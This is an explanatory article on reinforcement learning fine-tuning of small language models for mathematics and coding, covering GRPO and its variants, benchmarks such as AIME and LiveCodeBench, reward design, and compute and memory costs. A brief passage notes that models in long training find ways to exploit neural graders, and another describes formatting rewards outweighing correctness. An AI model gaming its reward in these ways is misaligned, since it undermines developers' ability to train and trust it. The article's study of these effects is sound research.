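# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of small language models: what it costs and what it achieves in mathematics and coding

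## Small language models, fine-tuning and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains an existing language model further. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Since early 2025, researchers have applied it widely to small language models, mostly in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer costs almost nothing. Some runs cost a few tens of dollars, and others take thousands of GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Researchers disagree about how much small models gain from it.

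### How a model writes, and what counts as small

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. Above zero, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation because it works by comparing better and worse attempts.

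Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a model that writes out its working can use intermediate results later in the answer, but an early mistake can also make later steps wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of writing out the working in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using a 6-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on school word problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer.

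A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. No agreed size separates small models from large ones. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found some published definitions with upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters and others based on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. The models discussed below have roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones appear only for comparison.

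Whether a model counts as small under the hardware definition depends mostly on how much memory it needs. In a common compressed format that uses one byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model about 70 GB. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), a study of small models for physics teaching in poorer regions, puts the practical limit for typical consumer devices at around 4 billion parameters, partly because larger models generate text too slowly on them.

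People train small models for narrow tasks because a small model trained well in one domain can often beat a larger general model there, and it costs less to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. That is a position paper arguing for small models, so the range is best read as an advocate's estimate, but the smaller model is almost certainly cheaper to serve. Small models are also attractive because they can run locally. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which tested small models on extracting relations from text, a 360-million-parameter model needed an estimated 120 milliseconds per extraction on a desktop processor with no graphics card. Running a model locally means the text never has to go to an outside company, which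 helps with privacy but does not guarantee it, since logs, telemetry and an unprotected disk can still expose the data.

### Three ways to teach one word problem

In one problem, paraphrased from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out how many cookies each person eats, and the answer is 6.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given worked answer token by token. Here a person might write that four times two dozen is 8 dozen, that 8 times 12 is 96, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the person wrote. A token with probability 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so low-probability tokens cause most of the change in the model.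 The method needs a worked solution for every problem, and the model trains only on text that somebody else wrote.

Distillation replaces the person with a stronger model, the teacher. In off-policy distillation, the teacher solves Beth's problem, perhaps at greater length and with a check at the end, and the student model goes through SFT on the result. This makes worked answers cheap to produce in bulk. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains the weakness of this method, which is that the student learns from situations the teacher gets into. If the student writes that a dozen is 10, a mistake the teacher never makes, nothing in its training covers what to do next. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The "10" would then get a heavy penalty, while the division that follows would get a very small one because it is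 correct given the wrong total.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the problem's final answer, in this case 6, and not a worked solution. Suppose the model writes eight complete answers, called rollouts, and three of them give 6 as the final answer. The verifier, a program that compares each final answer with the stored one, gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The model's solve rate on the problem is three eighths. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollouts and lowers it for the rest. Much of this work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does this by scoring each rollout against the others for the same problem. For a programming task, the verifier runs the code on a set of tests.

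The reward covers the whole answer, so a rollout that goes wrong when converting the dozens gets the same 0 as one that was nonsense from the first line. A rollout can also get the full reward through bad reasoning, for example by adding the 4 and the 2 in Beth's problem to reach 6. Cobbe and colleagues had noticed such false positives earlier, when they labelled solutions by their final answers. Developers accept this crude signal because it is hard to cheat in other ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the team avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because a model in long training finds ways to exploit them.

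| Method | Who writes the training answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | a person, or any other outside source | on every token |
| Off-policy distillation | the teacher model | on every token |
| On-policy distillation | the student model | on every token, from the teacher |
| RLVR | the student model | one reward per answer, from the verifier |

Any of these methods can adjust all of a model's parameters. They can also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small added set. All of these methods can cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before the new training.

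### The tests

Five tests recur in this literature. The easiest is GSM8K, a set of problems compiled by Cobbe and colleagues that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

MATH-500 is harder. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* as a representative subset of a larger collection called MATH. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the full collection holds 12,500 competition problems, and the 500 in the subset span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. AMC23 and AIME come from American school competitions, of which AIME is the harder. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning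 in Small LLMs*, list 40 problems for AMC23 and 30 for AIME24, the 2024 edition of AIME. AIME supplies 30 new problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so checking is trivial.

The usual benchmark for programming is LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024). It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with an average of about 17 tests per problem, and counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. Each problem carries its contest date, so evaluators can use only problems newer than the model's training data. Jain and colleagues found that several models' scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after the models' training cutoff or release, a likely sign that the models had seen the older problems in training.

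LiveCodeBench has also grown. Ecosyste.ms lists the first five releases with 400, 511, 612, 713 and 880 problems, and the wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 1,055 for the sixth, which was still the latest in July 2026. LiveCodeBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same release and the same range of dates. The newest problem in the sixth release is from April 2025, so filtering by date no longer protects against leakage for models with later training data.

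| Test | Content | Problems | Value of one problem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 500 | 0.2 |
| AMC23 | competition mathematics | 40 | 2.5 |
| AIME | harder competition mathematics | 30 a year | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | contest programming | 400 to 1,055 | 0.25 to 0.09 |

The last column deserves some attention. On AIME, a gain of 10 points is three problems.

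### One attempt or many

Because sampling is random, a score depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows and how they are counted. For example, a model might make four attempts at each of three problems, solving the first every time, the second once, and the third never.

- Pass@1 is accuracy with a single attempt per problem. An evaluator who looks only at one attempt will see either one problem solved (33%) or two (67%), depending on whether that attempt happens to be the lucky one on the second problem.
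- Avg@4 is that accuracy averaged over all four attempts: 5 correct answers out of 12, or 42%.
- Pass@4 is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts: two out of three, or 67%.

Papers generally write avg@k and pass@k for k attempts, but they don't use the labels consistently. Dang and Ngo define pass@1 as success on the first attempt, while *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for an average over multiple attempts, 64 on AIME. The average is steadier, especially on a test of 30 problems.

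Avg@k and pass@k measure different things, and training can raise one while lowering the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 on average and 90.0% at pass@64, so it solved some problems only occasionally. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that as they kept fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on the same worked solutions, its accuracy with one guess kept rising while its accuracy with 100 guesses fell. They attributed this to overconfidence, because the model had settled on fewer kinds of solution. They used SFT, but both measurements are also important for judging the effects of reinforcement learning.

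### Where the training starts

The starting checkpoint is the model before reinforcement learning begins, and it can be one of three kinds. A base model has only been pre-trained, that is, trained to predict the next token across a vast body of text. It may answer a question or continue with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developer has trained further to respond to requests. A distilled model here means one trained by SFT on the long worked answers of a larger reasoning model.

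These kinds of checkpoint differ widely in ability before reinforcement learning begins. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 7.9% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model about a fifth of that size, scores 28.9%. With a base model, part of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from learning to finish an answer and put it where the verifier checks for it. A distilled model mostly does that already, but its answers are long and so take more compute to sample. In one of Dang and Ngo's runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model often hit the limit of 4,096 tokens before reaching a final answer. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of checkpoint it started from. Even "base" is a loose description, since *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the web pages used to train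 DeepSeek's own base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its small models

Automatic grading of answers predates the current wave of work. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used it to train a second language model as a judge, which picked the best of 100 sampled solutions. They called the judge a verifier, but in RLVR the word usually means an ordinary program that checks answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step of a solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

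DeepSeek returned to rewarding correct final answers, along with a required format. It used only these rewards to train a base model with 671 billion parameters, without SFT first, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company published the method and the model weights in January 2025, and RLVR became a standard part of training reasoning models.

For its small models, however, DeepSeek chose distillation. It ran SFT on existing open models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, using 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and did not add a reinforcement learning stage. The team expected that such a stage could improve these models substantially, but left that work to other researchers. DeepSeek had reason to be cautious, since its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had brought no meaningful improvement on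 AIME because the answers became longer and repetitive. A later comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model also favoured distillation.

However, *DeepSeek-R1* also contains evidence that reinforcement learning can work on a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, nearly three times the score of its instruction-tuned version. It is harder to tell whether the training is worth the cost, because anyone with a limited budget can now start from a distilled checkpoint that somebody else has paid for. The cost therefore has to be weighed against how much reinforcement learning improves on that checkpoint.

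## How one reinforcement learning update works

A training run repeats one short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran it about 4,400 times on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cycle had five steps.

1. The software draws 256 problems from the training set.
2. The model writes eight rollouts for each problem, 2,048 in all, each up to about 15,000 tokens long.
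3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
4. The software compares the rewards within each group of eight and gives every rollout an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group.
5. An optimizer changes the model's weights, making the tokens of each rollout more or less likely according to its advantage.

The changed model then writes the rollouts for the next cycle.

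GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and the rarer outcome gets an advantage larger in magnitude. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each.

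Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the useful steps stand out only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

### The objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced GRPO. Training adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]
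$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over problems and sampled groups.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts in a group, $L_i$ is the length of the $i$-th rollout in tokens, and $t$ is a position in it.
- $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. It starts at 1.
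- $\varepsilon$ is the clipping width, usually 0.2.
- $D_{i,t}$ is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage increases $J$ only until $\rho$ reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage increases $J$ only until $\rho$ reaches 0.8. The minimum in the formula keeps the full correction for tokens that have moved in the wrong direction. Clipping has an effect only when the software makes several updates from the same rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch of rollouts, so $\rho$ stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, made 16 updates per batch.

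The penalty $D$ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If $x$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then $D = x - \log x - 1$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. It scored answers with a neural reward model, which is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so there was good reason to keep the language model from drifting. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this reason does not apply when an ordinary program checks the answers. They set $\beta$ to zero, as did He and colleagues and the *DAPO* team. This also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

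GRPO's larger saving comes from removing the value model, which its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), uses to estimate advantages. The value model predicts from a partly written answer how much reward will follow. It is typically about as large as the model being trained and learns alongside it, so it needs its own gradients and optimizer memory. It is also hard to train well, because the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO replaces its prediction with the group's mean reward, which requires sampling more answers per question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64.

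### Why a group needs both right and wrong answers

If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. In both cases, the problem adds nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty, even though the model has generated eight answers, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens in total.

How often this happens depends on the solve rate $p$. If the rollouts are independent, all eight are correct with probability $p^8$ and all eight are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

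$$
1-p^8-(1-p)^8 .
$$

| Solve rate | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Rollouts needed per mixed group, on average | Chance that a group of 64 is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 103 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 24 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 24 | 96% |

A weak model learns slowly from hard problems mainly because few of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. At a solve rate of 1%, it writes about 100 answers to get one such group, which usually has a single correct answer. A stronger model with a 50% solve rate on the same problem gets a mixed group almost every time. Small models have low solve rates on more problems, so a training set that suits a large model can leave a small one with no correct answers in most groups.

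A model's average score doesn't show how many groups are uniform, because a 50% average may come from problems it always solves and problems it never solves. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model they trained, He and colleagues assumed, based on earlier work, that about half of all groups are uniform.

A better algorithm cannot entirely remove this limit. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe the common methods as variants of one procedure, which samples answers, labels them right or wrong, and fine-tunes on the labelled answers with some choice of weights. They argue that no weighting helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, because there is nothing correct to reinforce. To check that their base models could produce correct answers, Liu and colleagues measured pass@8 on 500 MATH questions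 before training. All of the models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved enough problems within eight attempts to be trainable.

A method that uses the raw reward of 1 or 0, without comparing answers within a group, still updates the model when all eight answers are correct. But if the model always solves the problem, these updates average out to zero and add only noise. When all eight answers are wrong, neither this method nor group comparison updates the model.

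### Choosing problems near the middle

The simplest remedy is to remove problems before training. In *VibeThinker-3B*, a Sina Weibo report on a 3-billion-parameter model, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dropped every problem on which the checkpoint at the start of a training phase scored exactly 0 or 1. This takes one round of sampling. But the filter becomes outdated as the model improves. The *DAPO* team found that the number of problems with all answers correct kept rising during training. A fixed filter also discards hard problems that the model might have solved later in the run.

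Dynamic sampling instead filters problems during training. The software keeps drawing problems and sampling answers until it has a full batch of groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, and it discards the other groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which builds on this method, writes the condition as $0 < \hat p < 1$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group.

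*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the discarded answers still use computation. If half the groups are uniform, filling a batch takes twice as many rollouts. The *DAPO* team had already noted that in many systems the longest answers determine how long sampling takes, so extra answers may add little time. Their run with dynamic sampling also reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it. This argument is weaker for someone with one or two graphics processors, who has little spare capacity for the extra answers. He et al. trained without dynamic sampling and still saw steady improvement.

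Xu and colleagues also weighted the problems that remained. Their algorithm, MGPO (MaxEnt-guided policy optimization), multiplies each advantage by

$$
w(q)=\exp\big(-\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{ME}}(p(q)\,\|\,p_0)\big),\qquad p_0=0.5,
$$

where $p(q)$ is the share of correct answers in the group for problem $q$, $D_{\mathrm{ME}}$ measures how far that share is from one half, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the weight falls. To get a feel for the size of the effect, take $D_{\mathrm{ME}}$ to be the KL divergence between two coin flips and $\gamma$ to be 1. A group with four correct answers in eight then has a weight of 1, and a group with one correct answer has a weight of 0.73.

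MGPO changes the weight of groups with mixed rewards, but it has no effect on groups whose answers all receive the same reward, because their advantages are zero.

### Corrections to GRPO

Liu and colleagues found two biases in the GRPO formula, both caused by a division.

Dividing by the length $L_i$ spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0029 per token if it is 200 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 2,000. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones, which is consistent with wrong answers causing the growth in length.

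Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. It doubles the raw differences for a group with four correct answers in eight and triples them for a group with one correct answer in eight. Problems that the model solves in half its attempts still have the largest total effect on the update, but their lead over very easy and very hard problems shrinks.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean, and a constant replaces the answer's length. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, the length levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, with about the same accuracy, so the correction mainly saves tokens. The comparison also suggests that GRPO's formula may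 have caused some of the growth in answer length during DeepSeek's training, which is often interpreted as a sign of deeper reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer while accuracy stays flat.

The case for dropping the division by the standard deviation is less clear than the case for removing the length bias. Davis and Recht showed that, in the ideal case of very large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the training problems. Without the division, it does so on the average of $p$. Both functions rise with $p$, so a model able to solve every problem would reach the same result either way, and the choice would affect only which problems improve first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function over $p$, but they expect the best choice to vary by task.

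Small groups also reduce the difference in weight. In the ideal case, GRPO gives a problem with a 1% solve rate five times the weight of one with a 50% solve rate. With groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.4 under Davis and Recht's formula.

*DAPO* corrects the clip, which limits how much unlikely tokens can gain in probability but doesn't constrain very likely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to go further. For a token at 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* reports that the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly during training until the answers within some groups were nearly identical. This also makes it more likely that every answer in a group receives the same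 reward.

Their remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The difference compounds over repeated cycles. A token with a probability of 0.01 that rose by the maximum in each of ten cycles would reach about 0.06 with the old limit and 0.12 with the new one. The team kept the lower limit because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Clip-Higher is the only extra technique He and colleagues kept for their 1.5-billion-parameter models, and entropy stayed stable for thousands of steps.

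*DAPO* also has its own fix for the length problem, which is to average over all the tokens in a group so that each counts equally. On the 32-billion-parameter model, all the changes together raised avg@32 on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Dynamic sampling, added last, accounted for 8 of those 20 percentage points, Clip-Higher for 2 and the token average for 1. The team added each change on top of the previous ones, so these shares depend on the order.

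### Rewards for format and length

A verifier must extract the final answer from the model's output before checking it. Dang and Ngo gave the accuracy reward only for a final answer inside a LaTeX box, and added a separate reward for reasoning placed between a pair of tags. The *DAPO* team rewrote training problems so that every answer is a whole number, which is easier to check.

Extra rewards can compete with correctness. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters using a reward with four parts:

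| Part of the reward | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Correct answer (1.5 if within 10% of it) | 4.0 |
| Well-formed tags | 1.5 |
| Solution tags present | 1.0 |
| More than four calculation steps | 1.0 |

A correct answer with no tags and no marked steps scores 4.1, while an answer that is off by 8% but perfectly formatted scores 5.0. If both are in the same group, the update favours the wrong one. This kind of partial credit does create reward differences in groups where every answer is wrong, but those differences may reflect only formatting. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it can give a small formatting difference as much weight as a difference in correctness. If eight wrong answers differ only in that one lacks a tag, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones would get.

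Length rewards are meant to keep answers short enough for the available computing budget. Dang and Ngo tested a cosine reward, which gives short correct answers more than long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. It kept lengths between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, but peak accuracy on AMC23 and MATH-500 was lower than with the plain accuracy reward. *DAPO* subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher with this change. When He and colleagues added a similar penalty to their 1.5-billion-parameter run, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%, and entropy fell by more than half. Without any penalty, their model's answers had already shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps.

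The hard limit on length matters more than these rewards. The software cuts off any answer that reaches the limit, so the verifier finds no final answer and the reward is 0, even if the reasoning was sound. Suppose six of eight rollouts hit the limit and two short ones finish correctly. The advantages are the same +1.73 and −0.58 as before, but the update mostly penalises long reasoning.

Distilled small models are especially likely to run into the length limit because they write long answers. In Dang and Ngo's first run, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, answers began near 4,000 tokens and shrank to about 3,000 within 100 steps. After 200 steps they grew again, with unreadable passages and text in other languages, and accuracy fell below its starting level. A second run, with an even lower limit but some easier problems, did better at first, then declined after 150 to 200 steps. He and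 colleagues trained the same starting checkpoint for over 4,000 steps with a limit of about 15,000 tokens and saw no such collapse. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the short limit is the most likely cause.

One remedy is to leave cut-off answers out of the update, which raised the *DAPO* model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Another is to set a high limit on answer length from the start. Xu and colleagues trained their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit that increased in stages, which reduced compute and improved the results. On their 3-billion-parameter model, the same approach damaged long reasoning, and later stages with higher limits did not fully repair it, so they switched to a single limit of 64,000 tokens. They suspect that early truncation helped the older model by removing bad patterns that the newer model, trained on cleaner examples, no longer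 had.

### How much the details matter in the smallest models

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested several of these choices separately on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They began with a minimal setup of 32 problems per step, one rollout per problem, and the raw reward of 1 or 0 in place of an advantage. Next they used GRPO's advantage, computed from eight rollouts, but still updated the model on only one of them. Finally, they increased the number of rollouts to 64. The table shows pass@1 on the test problems, in percent.

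| Model and data | Before training | Raw reward, one rollout | GRPO advantage, one rollout | GRPO, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0 | 45 | 48 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2 | 46 | 56 | 63 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 0 | 60 | 65 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 22 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 9 | 27 | 31 | 37 |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 19 | 19 | 19 | 23 |

On GSM8K, the simplest method produced most of the gain, but much of that gain probably does not reflect better mathematical ability. The Qwen model solved 22% of competition problems before training, so it could almost certainly solve some school word problems too. The verifier was probably rejecting its answers because of their format, and training fixed that first.

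GRPO's advantage calculation added between 0 and 10 points. Qwen's 3-point gain on GSM8K could be chance, since the test has only 1,319 problems. Increasing the group size to 64 rollouts added 4 to 17 points but required far more sampling per step. This is consistent with larger groups being more likely to include a rare correct answer alongside the wrong ones. But much of the improvement did not carry over to new problems. With 64 rollouts, Llama reached 77% on the MATH problems it had trained on and 37% on new ones.

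Batch size mattered less. With eight rollouts per problem, increasing the batch from 32 to 128 problems per step changed test accuracy by −2 to +5 points. When Xie and colleagues fixed the total at 256 rollouts per step, 32 problems with eight rollouts each was the best split or close to it, and scored 1 to 16 points higher than 256 problems with one rollout each.

They also tried to get the benefit of a group of eight with less sampling, by comparing one new rollout with the stored rewards of seven older ones for the same problem. Accuracy matched that of eight new rollouts. If this result holds up, the method would remove most of the computation spent on sampling. But the result fits poorly with their earlier test, in which Qwen reached 48% on GSM8K when only one rollout per problem entered the update and 56% when all eight did. It needs to be replicated before anyone plans a training run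 around the saving.

None of the changes improved OLMo's performance on MATH much. Its solve rate of 19% should have produced many mixed groups, unless its successes were concentrated on a few easy problems. Xie and colleagues offer no explanation, and argue that researchers should focus more on finding out why some pairs of model and data respond so poorly than on further refining the algorithm.

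## Where the compute and memory go

A reinforcement learning run uses computing time to sample rollouts, check them and train on them. It also needs memory for the model's weights and for the optimizer state, the running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight. Most of these uses of time and memory also apply to SFT, but SFT does not sample rollouts, and sampling often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning.

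### Counting operations

To generate a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its $N$ parameters, or about $2N$ operations in total. Training on a token takes about $6N$: $2N$ to run the model forward, $2N$ to work out how the loss depends on each layer's inputs, and $2N$ to work out how it depends on the weights. Generating a token and training on it once therefore takes about $8N$ operations, a quarter of them for generation. These estimates leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the answer.

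He et al. published enough detail about their training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to apply these estimates to it. The run generated 2,048 answers at each of 4,380 steps, or about 9 million in total. A problem and its answer could together take up to about 16,000 tokens, but the answers averaged 4,000 to 5,000 for most of the run.

| | At the 16,000-token ceiling | At 4,500 tokens per answer |
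|---|---|---|
| Tokens in total | 144 billion | 40 billion |
| Operations for sampling | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations for training | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of what the GPUs could do at peak | 13% | 4% |

The last row compares the total with the capacity of the hardware, which was 32 A800 GPUs running for about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. An A800 performs at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the 32 GPUs could have performed at most about 1.3 × 10²² operations in that time. The run needed about 4% of that. This estimate is probably low, because the early answers were longer and the formula leaves out some of the software's work. Even if the true count were twice as high, the run would have used less than a tenth of the GPUs' capacity.

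Comparisons of compute between runs often use the maximum answer length instead of the typical length. He et al. say that their run used half the compute of ProRL-V2, a more complicated recipe for the same starting checkpoint. They estimated this by multiplying the number of answers by the maximum length and assuming that ProRL-V2 had discarded half of its groups. Using actual token counts could raise or lower the ratio.

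### Why sampling takes so long

To generate each token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. A model with 1.5 billion parameters at two bytes each has 3 GB of weights, which an A800 reads in about 1.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so a GPU generating a single answer spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

Writing many answers at once is more efficient because the GPU can use each read of the weights for all of them. In the run above, each GPU had an average of 64 answers to write per step. That raises the arithmetic time to about 0.6 milliseconds per token position, still less than half the time spent reading the weights. Training uses the hardware better because the text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens per read.

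Memory limits how many answers a GPU can write at once. For each unfinished answer, the software stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the GPU has to read it along with the weights.

Long answers also hold up the whole batch. As the short ones finish, fewer answers share each read of the weights, and the last one may run alone. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports about 14 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model writing a single answer on a 48 GB L40S GPU. At that speed, an 8,192-token answer takes nearly two minutes, however quickly the others finish.

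In their training runs on a 27-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, sampling took between 70% and 82% of the time in each step, although it accounted for well under half of the operations.

### Checking the answers

In mathematics, the verifier needs little compute. He et al. used a rule-based program and avoided symbolic algebra software because it would have required more computation. They also tried adding a more forgiving verifier, which recognizes more correct answers, to a run that already had a length penalty. The extra checking didn't improve accuracy on AIME 2024, which levelled off at 45%, compared with 50% for the penalty alone. The researchers could only guess at the reason.

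Testing programs takes more work. With LiveCodeBench's average of 17 tests per problem, a batch of 2,048 answers would need about 35,000 test runs. These can run in parallel on ordinary processors, but the GPUs may have to wait for the slowest program to finish.

### What fills the memory

*PocketRL*, a report on low-cost training (Chung and Du, November 2026), lists what a run has to keep in memory for the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

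| | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights for sampling | 14.19 GiB | shared with training |
| 16-bit weights for training | 14.19 GiB | 14.19 GiB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 28.37 GiB | none |
| Rounding remainder | none | 3.04 GiB |
| Optimizer state | 56.74 GiB | 0.61 GiB |
| Total | 113 GiB | 18 GiB |

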